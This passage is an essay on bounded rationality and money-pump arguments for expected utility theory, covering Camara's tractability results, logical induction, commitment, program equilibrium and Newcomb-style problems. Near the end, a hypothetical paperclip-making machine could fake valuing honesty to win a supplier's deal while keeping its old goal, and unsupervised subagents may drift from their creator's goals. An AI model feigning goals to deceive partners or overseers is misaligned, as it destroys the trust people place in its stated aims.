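The number of beliefs grows in the same way. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about only 50 logically unrelated claims. In general, it would have to store a probability and a utility for every combination of true and false claims, which comes to more than two quadrillion numbers. Simple goals greatly reduce the number of utilities. If the robot cares about only 20 of the claims, it needs about a million utilities, and if the value of a combination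 is also the sum of the values of its parts, it needs 40.

A complete list of options still wouldn't be enough for someone who doesn't know how to weigh them. A commenter under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives the example of designing a vase. Engineers usually assign weights to properties such as strength, cost and size, then look for the design with the highest total. But the designer may not know how much strength to give up for beauty until they have several good vases to compare. Fixing the weights before then risks rejecting the vase the designer would have liked best.

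### Which goals can an agent maximise in time?

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Modibo Camara (2021) asks which utility functions an agent could maximise in a reasonable time. He calls a method of choosing "tractable" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. A method whose steps grow like n² or n³ is tractable, but checking all 2ⁿ baskets is not.

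The easy case is a utility function that adds up, so that

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where x₁ is what the agent gets from the first decision, x₂ what it gets from the second, and so on. The agent can then take each decision by itself. With 50 yes-or-no decisions, it has to evaluate only 100 options. Economists call this way of deciding narrow choice bracketing.

Camara gives a harder case, in which someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She chooses whether to receive an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and chooses separately for an orange, which depends on the same toss. She always has something to eat if she picks different sides for the two fruits, but goes hungry half the time if she picks the same side for both. If she considers each fruit on its own, though, she will see no difference between heads and tails.

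With two fruits, anyone can see the answer. With many fruits and many possible outcomes of chance, the task becomes as hard as a well-known puzzle in computer science. The aim of the puzzle is to set a row of switches to meet as many requirements as possible from a list, where a requirement might be "either switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off". Camara turns any such list into a fruit problem. Each switch becomes a choice between two ways of receiving a fruit. A requirement is then picked at random, and each choice that meets it yields its fruit. Extra fruits add no utility, so the expected utility of a set of choices is the fraction of the requirements it meets. Anyone who could always find the best choices quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

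A fast method for the puzzle would prove that P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a computer-checked proof of the corresponding claim in algebra, which Anthropic published in November 2026.

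Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, an agent that treats its decisions symmetrically can tractably maximise only utility functions that are sums of separate utilities, one for each decision. An investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from is such an agent. If she cares only about her total income, she can tractably maximise her expected utility only if she is indifferent to risk. A cautious investor whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth satisfies all four axioms, but if she holds many assets, no tractable method will always find her best portfolio.

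Agents that treat some decisions differently from others have a little more freedom. Suppose someone is choosing among 20 cities and deciding whether to buy each of 50 products, such as sunscreen or a winter coat. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. She can plan her purchases for each city, which takes 2,000 evaluations, and then pick the city with the best plan.

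Camara describes how far this freedom extends by drawing a dot for each decision and a line between any two that the agent can't value separately. He then deletes dots or merges neighbouring ones to make the largest possible group in which every dot has a line to every other. Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the agent's task is tractable only if doubling the number of decisions adds at most a roughly fixed number of dots to this group. In the city example, the group never has more than two dots.

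### What deciding piece by piece can cost

An agent that makes each decision separately can satisfy all four axioms and still lose money needlessly. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an example with two decisions. People chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. They also chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

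Their choices are compatible with a utility function in which a dollar from the first decision counts differently from a dollar from the second. The axioms allow this, but someone who cares only about total money has given up $10 for nothing.

People often decide piece by piece. In the experiments reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 68% to 78% of subjects did so, and only 6% to 13% considered their decisions together. Computing limits can't be the whole explanation, since people also decide piece by piece in Tversky and Kahneman's problem, where the two decisions allow only four combinations.

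### How much does the worst case matter?

Camara's theorem concerns methods that choose the best option from every menu. It doesn't imply that any particular menu, or any finite list of known money pumps, is too hard, because a method could memorise the answers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow also points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing programs work well on the problems people care about.

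Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, discusses a method of choosing that takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for something worse on the remaining 1%. Camara agrees that stopping early may be reasonable, but it violates the axioms, which apply to all menus. He thinks anyone who dislikes this focus on the worst case should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality.

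That is a fair reply to economists who assume perfect maximisation. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that capable agents will come close to maximising expected utility, because an agent that is right 99% of the time does come close. What happens to agents that put consistency first matters more for that prediction.

### Better results from inconsistent choices

Camara shows that an agent may have to give up most of what it wants in order to be consistent. Suppose a wheel has 102 equal segments and a player has 100 tickets. She can have each ticket pay $1 on a segment of its own, or $1 on either of the last two segments. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings, so she would like to spread the tickets over different segments.

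An agent whose utility function adds up across tickets compares the options for each ticket separately. Two segments are better than one, so it picks the last two segments every time. It wins $100 with probability 2/102 and otherwise wins nothing. By the player's own measure, that is worth 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20.

Suppose she places the tickets in order, taking account of those she has already placed but ignoring those still to come. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. She puts the first ticket on the last two segments. Adding a second ticket there would raise her utility on those segments only from 1 to 1.41, so she does better to put it on its own segment, and the same is true of every later ticket. She wins $1 on 101 of the 102 segments, for an expected utility of 0.99, about five times what she would get by putting every ticket on the last two segments.

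Camara proves that for many goals, including this one, the greedy method always secures at least half of the best possible expected utility. He also proves, again under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no tractable method that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction. Such a method has to treat many of its decisions separately, so there is always a menu like the wheel on which it does badly. As the number of decisions grows, the fraction it can guarantee shrinks towards zero.

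The greedy method breaks Continuity because it gives each decision absolute priority over the next. That alone doesn't expose the player to a sure loss. She could do better still by running both the greedy method and a consistent one, then taking whichever result has the higher expected utility. Her choices would then fit no single ranking, which might let someone exploit her, but she would do at least as well on every menu as with the consistent method alone.

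The agent's goals haven't changed, and expected utility is still the right measure of how well she does. But she has a reason to stop trying to make choices that look like expected utility maximisation to an observer.

### Bets on a digit of pi

In Camara's menus, the player can easily compare any two options, but finding the best of a huge number is hard. Sometimes even comparing two options is hard. Camara imagines a holding company that tells an investor its profits will be high if a delivery problem has a route shorter than some length. The investor may know every fact about the roads and still be unable to tell whether the shares are worth buying.

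Gustafsson could say that the agent still has a preference, because she is disposed to rank the options once she compares them. But if the comparison would take her a century, that disposition can't help her choose now.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of what it follows from, so you should be certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, you should be certain that it isn't. A probability of 10% seems sensible to someone who hasn't done the calculation, but it is incoherent in both cases.

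It also exposes you to a sure loss. Suppose you will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Someone who has calculated the digit buys the bet from you if it is a 7 and sells it to you if it isn't. You lose 90 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second, and since the digit couldn't have been different, you could never have won. Garrabrant and his co-authors credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that you don't in order to exploit you this way.

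A defender of money pumps can answer that the result of a finished calculation is inside information, which Gustafsson doesn't allow an exploiter to have. This excuses the loss, but it concedes that a rational agent can be unsure of something that follows from what it already knows. Such an agent can't have the probabilities the theory requires. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, gives a general reason to expect this: making probabilities obey the laws of probability takes computation.

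### From Hacking to logical induction

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking tried to relax the standard. He proposed that you don't have to be as sure of a conclusion as of its premises until you have worked out that it follows from them. He also discussed weaker versions of the Dutch-book test, under which losing to a bookmaker who knows more logic than you would not make you irrational. As Garrabrant and his co-authors point out, relaxing the rule leaves open what probability you should assign before you have the proof. Without some constraint, you could assign a probability of 99% to a guess about the digit of π for no reason.

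Their own answer, logical induction, treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Each day a slow but reliable theorem-prover adds to the list of proved claims, and the agent adjusts its prices. Traders look for ways to make money from the agent.

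A trader "exploits" the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market it runs. This condition forces the agent to learn. If its price for a claim kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a simple trader could buy low and sell high for ever. If it kept underpricing a recognisable family of theorems, a trader could buy them and wait for the proofs. So the agent learns to price such theorems highly long before the theorem-prover proves them. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, the agent settles on a probability of about 10% that any given one is a 7.

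The paper also proves that such agents are possible. For any one trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The construction combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can't profit.

This requirement is much weaker than Gustafsson's, since he takes a single needless payment to reveal a fault. An agent could lose a million dollars to a trader and still count as a logical inductor, provided the losses eventually stop growing. It could also lose without limit to a trader with more computing power than the definition allows. That seems the right kind of concession for an agent that has to learn from its mistakes, but it means giving up the idea that any avoidable sure loss is irrational.

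### Trusting a later self that has thought for longer

A logical inductor's present probability for a claim is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, but this alone doesn't mean it trusts those later probabilities. An agent at 50% might expect to learn the truth tomorrow and then believe the opposite, and the average would still be 50%.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a theorem that excludes such cases. Roughly, if P is the agent's probability now and P′ is its probability on some later day, then for any claim H in an efficiently computable sequence,

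P(H, given that P′(H) > p) is at least about p.

This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but it can't hold exactly. Let H be the claim "my probability for H tomorrow will be below 50%". If the agent learns that tomorrow's probability will be above 50%, it knows that H is false, so it should give H a probability near 0, not above 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp condition that the later probability exceeds p with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a narrow range above p. The agent then doesn't learn the exact later probability, so it can't use that figure to improve on its later judgement.

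A logical inductor therefore has much of the trust in its own reasoning that the Löbian obstacle rules out for an agent relying on proof alone. But the inductor's later self follows the same method with more time to think, whereas the chemist expects a persuasive rival to mislead her, so the theorem does not help her. The theorem also concerns beliefs about mathematics, while the money pumps depend on trust in one's future choices.

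Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't decide what is worth thinking about. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a particular task will need.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses about how to choose, each with a predicted reward for following it. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards predicted.

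Suppose you can take 50 cents each day or open a box that contains $1 if the answer to a hard calculation is even. You can't do the calculation in time. One hypothesis is that you'll get 80 cents on average if you open the box on days when some simple pattern appears. You don't need to know why the pattern would matter. You can test the hypothesis by opening the box on those days, record the results and continue if the box pays as predicted.

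A theory in which the agent learns from its record over a long series of decisions avoids a contradiction that can arise when an agent that knows every logical consequence faces an environment containing a description of the agent itself. It also gives a bounded agent a procedure it can carry out. But the rewards are already numbers, so the theory takes for granted the single scale of value that the money-pump argument tries to establish. The theory also does not help much with one difficult decision that will never come up again, because the agent needs a long record to learn from.

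### Measuring inconsistency

If an agent cannot be perfectly consistent, a defender of the axioms can still recommend getting closer to consistency, but this requires a way to measure how far the agent's preferences are from consistent.

Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a probability of 0.9 and its negation a probability of 0.3. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.20 and pays out only $1, so she loses 20 cents. With $10 bets she would lose $2, but her beliefs would be no more inconsistent. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld therefore proposed measuring inconsistency by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. Several reasonable measures of that size exist, and they can rank the same sets of beliefs differently.

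The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued for a measure of a person's overall inconsistency. On a measure based only on the most profitable bet per dollar, someone with a hundred separate mistakes could score no worse than someone with one. Another approach measures how far a person's probabilities are from the nearest consistent set. The mathematician would have to change her probabilities by a total of at least 0.2 to make them consistent, which matches her loss on $1 bets.

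### Do partial repairs help?

The mathematician can repair her beliefs in different ways. Her error here is the sum of the squared differences between her two probabilities and the truth values of the claims, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| Conjecture | Negation | Sure loss on $1 bets | Error if the conjecture is true | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | $0.20 | 0.100 | 1.300 |
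| 0.85 | 0.25 | $0.10 | 0.085 | 1.285 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | none | 0.080 | 1.280 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | none | 0.180 | 0.980 |

Lowering both probabilities equally makes her beliefs more accurate whether or not the conjecture is true, even if she stops halfway. Lowering only the first also makes her consistent, but if the conjecture is true, it makes her beliefs less accurate.

Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a gambler gives the horse Ash a 0.4 chance of winning, Birch a 0.4 chance, and "Ash or Birch" a 0.8 chance, but also gives Ash a 0.8 chance of losing. He notices that his probabilities for Ash winning and losing add up to 1.2, so he lowers his probability that Ash will win to 0.2. Now his probabilities for Ash and Birch add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on each horse from him for a total of 60 cents, sell him a $1 bet on "Ash or Birch" for 80 cents,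 and keep the 20 cents whichever horse wins. He could have been made to lose the same amount before the repair. He should instead have lowered his probability that Ash would lose to 0.6.

With this measure of error, a step straight towards the nearest consistent set of probabilities always helps. But to find that direction, the gambler has to know how all his claims are logically related, and a bounded agent often doesn't.

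Repairing choices takes resources too. Camara notes that an agent can always add instructions for choosing perfectly from some favoured group of menus. This may make its choices from other menus slower or worse, so the agent needs a reason to think the favoured menus matter more.

### Who supervises the thinkers?

An agent may also delegate difficult thinking to parts of itself or to other agents. Salamon's comparison with a company that hires brilliant young scientists was about the downsides of keeping such thinkers loyal. In the comments on her post, she gives an example in which these downsides outweigh the benefits.

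In her example, a mind wants only to map one branch of mathematics, B. Work on other branches might help with B, and supervision takes time, so the mind may do better by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and letting them work unsupervised. Suppose it has 100 hours of thinking time. Strict supervision would take half of them, leaving 50 for B. Unsupervised researchers might spend 30 hours on other things that interest them and 70 on B.

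The mind gets more of what it wants by creating researcher minds with different goals. Its own preferences may still satisfy every axiom, but the system as a whole no longer behaves like a single agent pursuing B. The researchers might use their results for their own purposes. Salamon uses the phrase "mind cancers" for new goals that take over parts of a mind's processor.

One reply is that checking often takes less effort than discovering. A supervisor can verify a proof without being able to find it. That helps when the work comes with a proof, but the supervisor can't learn from it which questions the researchers chose to ignore, or whether their goals have drifted. It is unknown how much of its resources an advanced artificial mind would have to devote to supervision, and Salamon doesn't claim to know.

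### An ideal to approximate?

Defenders of expected utility theory usually reply that it describes which options are best and leaves open how to find them. In Schwarz's example, you can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which way is better. If calculating takes effort, turning one way or the other generally has a higher expected utility than calculating. So according to the theory itself, it may be better not to calculate.

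Simple methods often work. To catch a ball, you can run so that your angle to it stays within a certain range, without computing its path. Habits and plans save effort in the same way. Schwarz adds that an agent can make decisions easier by changing what it values. Someone who values following orders usually has an easy choice, and a preference for known odds, as in Ellsberg's example, saves people the work of estimating unknown ones. These agents can satisfy expected utility theory, but they do so by acquiring different goals, and someone who values obedience may be given bad orders.

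Other cases are harder to explain this way. Schwarz imagines offering you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and saying so would maximise your expected utility if your beliefs were consistent. But no habit or rule of thumb will lead you to those numbers in time. A defender can say that an ideal doesn't have to be reachable, just as a map doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but the comparison works only if getting closer to the ideal is an improvement.

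In Camara's wheel example, the consistent player satisfies the axioms and gets about 0.20, while the greedy player violates them and gets 0.99. Getting as much expected utility as possible is still a sensible aim for both. But that aim is different from making one's choices fit the axioms, and a bounded agent may have to violate the axioms to achieve it.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good drew a related distinction between type I rationality, which is perfect, and type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops this idea. It looks for the program that does best on a given machine, rather than the action that would be best for an agent with unlimited time. The paper suggests, without proof, that a simple design that would choose perfectly if it ran infinitely fast may be a poor starting point for finding that program.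 The wheel is an example of how this could happen.

None of this refutes the normative version for an agent with unlimited computing power. Gustafsson's pumps apply to agents that know the whole decision problem and keep their preferences anyway. The greedy player, by contrast, would choose the best arrangement of tickets if she could see it. Her inconsistent choices come from the method she uses to save time. A pump short enough for her to work through gives her no reason to abandon that method on a menu with 2¹⁰⁰ options.

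The predictive version depends on what shapes the agent. If menus like the wheel are common, training that rewards good results will favour the greedy method over the consistent one, even if the agent sometimes loses a few cents to an exploiter. More computing power lets an agent handle longer menus perfectly, but each doubling of its speed adds only one yes-or-no choice to the menus it can search exhaustively.

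## What if others can see or predict how the agent decides?

When other people can see or predict how an agent decides, its way of deciding affects which offers and threats it receives, as well as how it answers them. A lender wants to know in advance whether a borrower is the kind of person who repays, and a blackmailer wants to know whether a victim is the kind who gives in. By contrast, the wheel pays the greedy player according to where she puts her tickets, however she chose to place them, and the dean responds only to the swaps that the candidate accepts or refuses.

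If others can see or predict how an agent decides, the agent might benefit from a way of deciding that looks faulty in a money pump. Whether this gives it a reason to violate the axioms depends on what they are responding to.

### The advantage of being unable to give in

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by losing the ability to do something. Suppose a shopkeeper's safe has a time lock that prevents anyone from opening it before nine. A robber who knows this gains nothing by threatening her at eight. Without the lock, she would have one more option and be in more danger. But if the robber doesn't know about the lock, he may threaten her anyway, and she can't give him the money to make him leave.

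A known refusal to give in can deter robbers, as the lock does. Suppose the safe holds $10,000, and the shopkeeper would pay $50,000 to avoid the injury the robber threatens. If she cares only about money and safety, she will open the safe, which gives a robber who can predict this a reason to come. But if she would also pay $60,000 to avoid the disgrace of giving in, she will refuse, and a robber who can predict her refusal will stay away.

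Her preferences can satisfy all four axioms. A shopkeeper who would refuse every threat, however large, violates Continuity, because she would rather be injured than accept even the tiniest chance of giving in. But there is a limit to what robbers can threaten, so a large enough dislike of giving in would protect her just as well.

### A conscience that others can partly see

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied a similar idea to honesty. A blush may expose a lie, but someone known to blush is easier to trust. In Frank's model, the tastes that emerge are those that help people commit to actions that will later seem unattractive.

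A simple game shows how visible such a taste has to be. Two strangers have $1 each. Each can keep the dollar or pass it to the other, who then gets $2. They choose at the same time and never meet again. If both pass, they get $2 each, and if both keep, they get $1 each. If only one passes, that person gets nothing and the other gets $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each player is $1 richer by keeping, whatever the other does.

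Now suppose some people have a conscience. They would pay $1.50 to avoid the guilt of keeping their dollar from another conscientious person, so they pass it to anyone they take to be conscientious. They feel no guilt towards cheats, who always keep their dollar. Let r be the share of conscientious people in the population, and a the probability that a conscientious person correctly judges whether a stranger is conscientious.

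A conscientious player receives $2 when her partner is conscientious and recognises her, which has probability ra. She gives up $1 when she correctly recognises a conscientious partner, also with probability ra, or mistakes a cheat for one, with probability (1 − r)(1 − a). Her average winnings are therefore

1 + 2ra − ra − (1 − r)(1 − a) = a + r.

A cheat keeps his dollar and receives $2 whenever a conscientious partner misjudges him, so his average is 1 + 2r(1 − a). The conscientious player earns more if

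a > (1 + r) / (1 + 2r).

| Share of conscientious people | Accuracy above which a conscience pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 25% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 68% |
| Nearly everyone | 67% |

If people's judgements about who has a conscience are no better than a coin toss, having one is never an advantage. At 80% accuracy, it is an advantage only when more than a third of the population has one. To benefit, a few honest people among cheats would need either very good judgement or some way of meeting each other more often than they would by chance.

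The conscientious player is an expected utility maximiser. She cares about money and guilt, and she most wants to pass the dollar to someone she trusts.

### Gauthier's cooperators

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to get the same result without assuming that anyone has a conscience. He described "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return and otherwise pursue their own interests. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. The arithmetic of the dollar game also applies to his cooperators, because it depends on their actions rather than their feelings.

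That arithmetic takes the share of cooperators as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, the share depends on what they all choose, and if everyone else cheats, cheating is the better choice. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises the related objection that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers.

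Gauthier's cooperator also faces a difficulty when the time comes to choose. She still prefers $3 to $2, so she acts against her preferences when she passes her dollar, much like the contestant who turned down a million dollars. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, divides the interaction into three steps: people form their characters, inspect each other's, and then choose. Before the inspection, the most profitable disposition is to cooperate with other cooperators. Once her partner has chosen, that disposition can't earn her anything more, and it becomes most profitable to be disposed to keep the dollar. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition is most profitable, she should now switch.

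Gauthier could answer that nobody would have trusted an agent who was going to switch dispositions, so the disposition that is best for her overall is one she keeps. MacIntosh replies that what is best overall also changes once the partner has chosen. The agent could have made her disposition irrevocable, but then it would force her to cooperate, which isn't the same as making cooperation a rational choice.

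MacIntosh's own solution is for her to change what she wants. If she cares only about money, she can see that she'd make more by coming to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences of their own. Given her old preferences, she should acquire the new ones, and once she has them, she wants to cooperate. MacIntosh concludes that a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would serve it better. The agent ends up with something like Frank's conscience, and according to standard rational choice theory, she should both change her preferences and then cooperate.

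### Changing one's own final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to artificial agents in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Bostrom listed some exceptions, two of them social, and Byrnes brings up the list in a comment under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*.

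The first is social signalling. If potential partners can inspect an agent's goals, it may lose valuable deals because they see that it would break its word whenever that benefited it. It could fix this by adopting a final goal of keeping its commitments. The second is that others may have preferences about the agent's goals and may reward or punish it accordingly, even if those goals never affect how it treats them. Byrnes connects both to the possibility that other powerful agents can read minds to some extent.

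In both exceptions, one utility function replaces another. Suppose a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and a steel supplier will deal only with machines that value honesty for its own sake. The machine may make more paperclips if it comes to value honesty as well. It would then turn down some chances to make paperclips by lying, but its preferences could satisfy every axiom before and after the change. The supplier must be able to tell a real change from a pretence. Otherwise, the machine could get the steel by pretending and keep its old goal.

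### Which preferences survive?

People can also acquire such preferences without choosing them. *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each pair plays a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player does as well as possible by their own preferences, given what the other does. But the game's material payoffs determine which preferences spread. An outcome is stable if everyone in the population earns the same payoff and no small group of newcomers with other preferences can earn more.

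When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives players the highest payoff they could get by both using the same strategy. Suppose everyone in the dollar game keeps their dollar. Newcomers who don't care what happens could keep theirs when they meet a local and pass when they meet each other. They would do as well as the locals in most meetings and better in the rest, so they would spread. When everyone passes, no such improvement is possible, and in this game that outcome can be stable.

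When nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its material payoffs. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* explain that, without observation, every type of player faces the same mix of behaviour from others, so the type that comes closest to maximising its material payoff does best. In the dollar game, a conscience that nobody can see costs its owner a dollar each time and brings in nothing, so in a stable outcome everyone keeps their dollar. Dekel and his co-authors also found that even a small chance of observation can upset some inefficient outcomes that would otherwise be stable.

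Visible preferences can also be an advantage outside cooperation. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game, a player can gain from some distortion of their real payoffs. Suppose two bakers sell trays of cakes in the same town. The price of a tray is $12 minus $1 for every tray they bake between them, and baking is free. If both care only about profit, each bakes 4 trays and earns $16.

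Now suppose one baker loves selling cakes, so each tray she sells is worth an extra $3 to her, and her rival knows this. He expects her to bake a lot, so he bakes only 3 trays. She bakes 6, the price is $3, and she earns $18 while he earns $9. If he doesn't know this about her, he still bakes 4 trays. She then bakes 5 or 6 and earns $15 or $12, less than if she cared only about profit.

The baker's enthusiasm is just another term in her utility function. A population of bakers like her wouldn't maximise profit, but that doesn't show they would violate the axioms.

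### Programs that read each other

An agent's way of deciding is most visible when the agent is a computer program whose code the other players can read. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's code as input and then chooses an action for its player.

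In the dollar game, a player could submit a program that passes the dollar if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it. If both players submit this program, each gets $2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that keeps its dollar, and so gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once and so can't punish a cheat afterwards. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee against a hostile opponent.

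Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space stops two otherwise identical programs from matching. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues later designed programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. Löb's theorem, which stopped an agent from approving its successors, helps here. The programs can prove that if there is a proof that they both cooperate, then they do. By the theorem, it follows that there is a proof that they both cooperate, so each program can find one and cooperate.

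The people submitting these programs can be ordinary expected utility maximisers. They are choosing between programs, and the one that sometimes gives away its dollar has the best consequences. A program that always kept its dollar would do worse, because the other program would read its code and keep its own dollar too.

### Newcomb's problem

Often somebody has predicted what the agent will do even though nobody has submitted a program. Robert Nozick introduced the standard example to philosophy in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. She has already filled the boxes, and you must decide whether to take only the opaque box or both.

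Suppose her predictions are right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Someone who takes only the opaque box gets an average of $990,000, and someone who takes both gets an average of $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, you calculate an action's expected utility using the probabilities you would have if you learned that you were taking it, so the theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

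Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and whatever is in it, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so the theory recommends taking both. Salamon notes in a footnote that causal decision theory follows if a creature's thoughts affect the world only through its actions. The predictor violates that assumption, because she filled the box according to how she expected you to think.

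People who take one box usually end up richer, but defenders of the causal theory don't think this shows that taking one box is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that the people who took one box were lucky to find a million dollars in it, and that each of them could have had another $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, much as the eccentric gave prizes for circular preferences.

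Newcomb's problem also differs from a money pump, because the person who takes both boxes doesn't pay for anything they could have kept. They might expect the opaque box to be empty, and so refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a case in which the causal decision theorist does pay. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer cares only about his average winnings.

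Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the seller makes an average profit of 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist sees this and buys nothing.

A causal decision theorist reasons from what he believes about the boxes before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy neither box, the first box or the second box. Each box contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so the chance that it does is p₀ + p₂ for the first box and p₀ + p₁ for the second. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a chance of 50% or more. He calculates that this box is worth at least $1.50 and buys it for $1. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

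So far the buyer loses only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer already knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he treats that purchase as a fact to predict. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

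This fits the strict definition of a money pump, since the buyer knew about both offers in advance. If the seller's prediction seems to give her inside information, an independent predictor can fill the boxes and hand them to her unopened. The buyer's preferences among prospects satisfy expected utility theory. He wants more money and is neutral about risk, so his utility function is the number of dollars he has. He still loses 20 cents, so being exploitable is not a sure sign of violating the axioms.

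### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

He could try to be unpredictable, but he would have to be completely unpredictable. Suppose the seller can predict which box he will buy with only 55% accuracy. She can put $2.10 in the other one. He still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, but she pays out about 95 cents on average for each dollar she takes. People are rarely unpredictable enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is himself a program that makes no random choices, anyone with a copy of his code can predict him perfectly.

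Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. But causal decision theory never makes him strictly prefer tossing a coin to choosing a box directly, so he might not do it. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if she saw a coin. He would then expect to lose money by tossing it, so he would go back to choosing a box directly.

A defender might also say that it's normal for a person's choices on Monday and Tuesday to conflict. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist will pay to commit himself to taking one box before the prediction, but will take both if he chooses afterwards. That makes sense, because an early commitment can affect the prediction. In the seller's case, though, she made her prediction on Sunday, so the only relevant change between Monday and Tuesday is that the purchase is no longer in the future.

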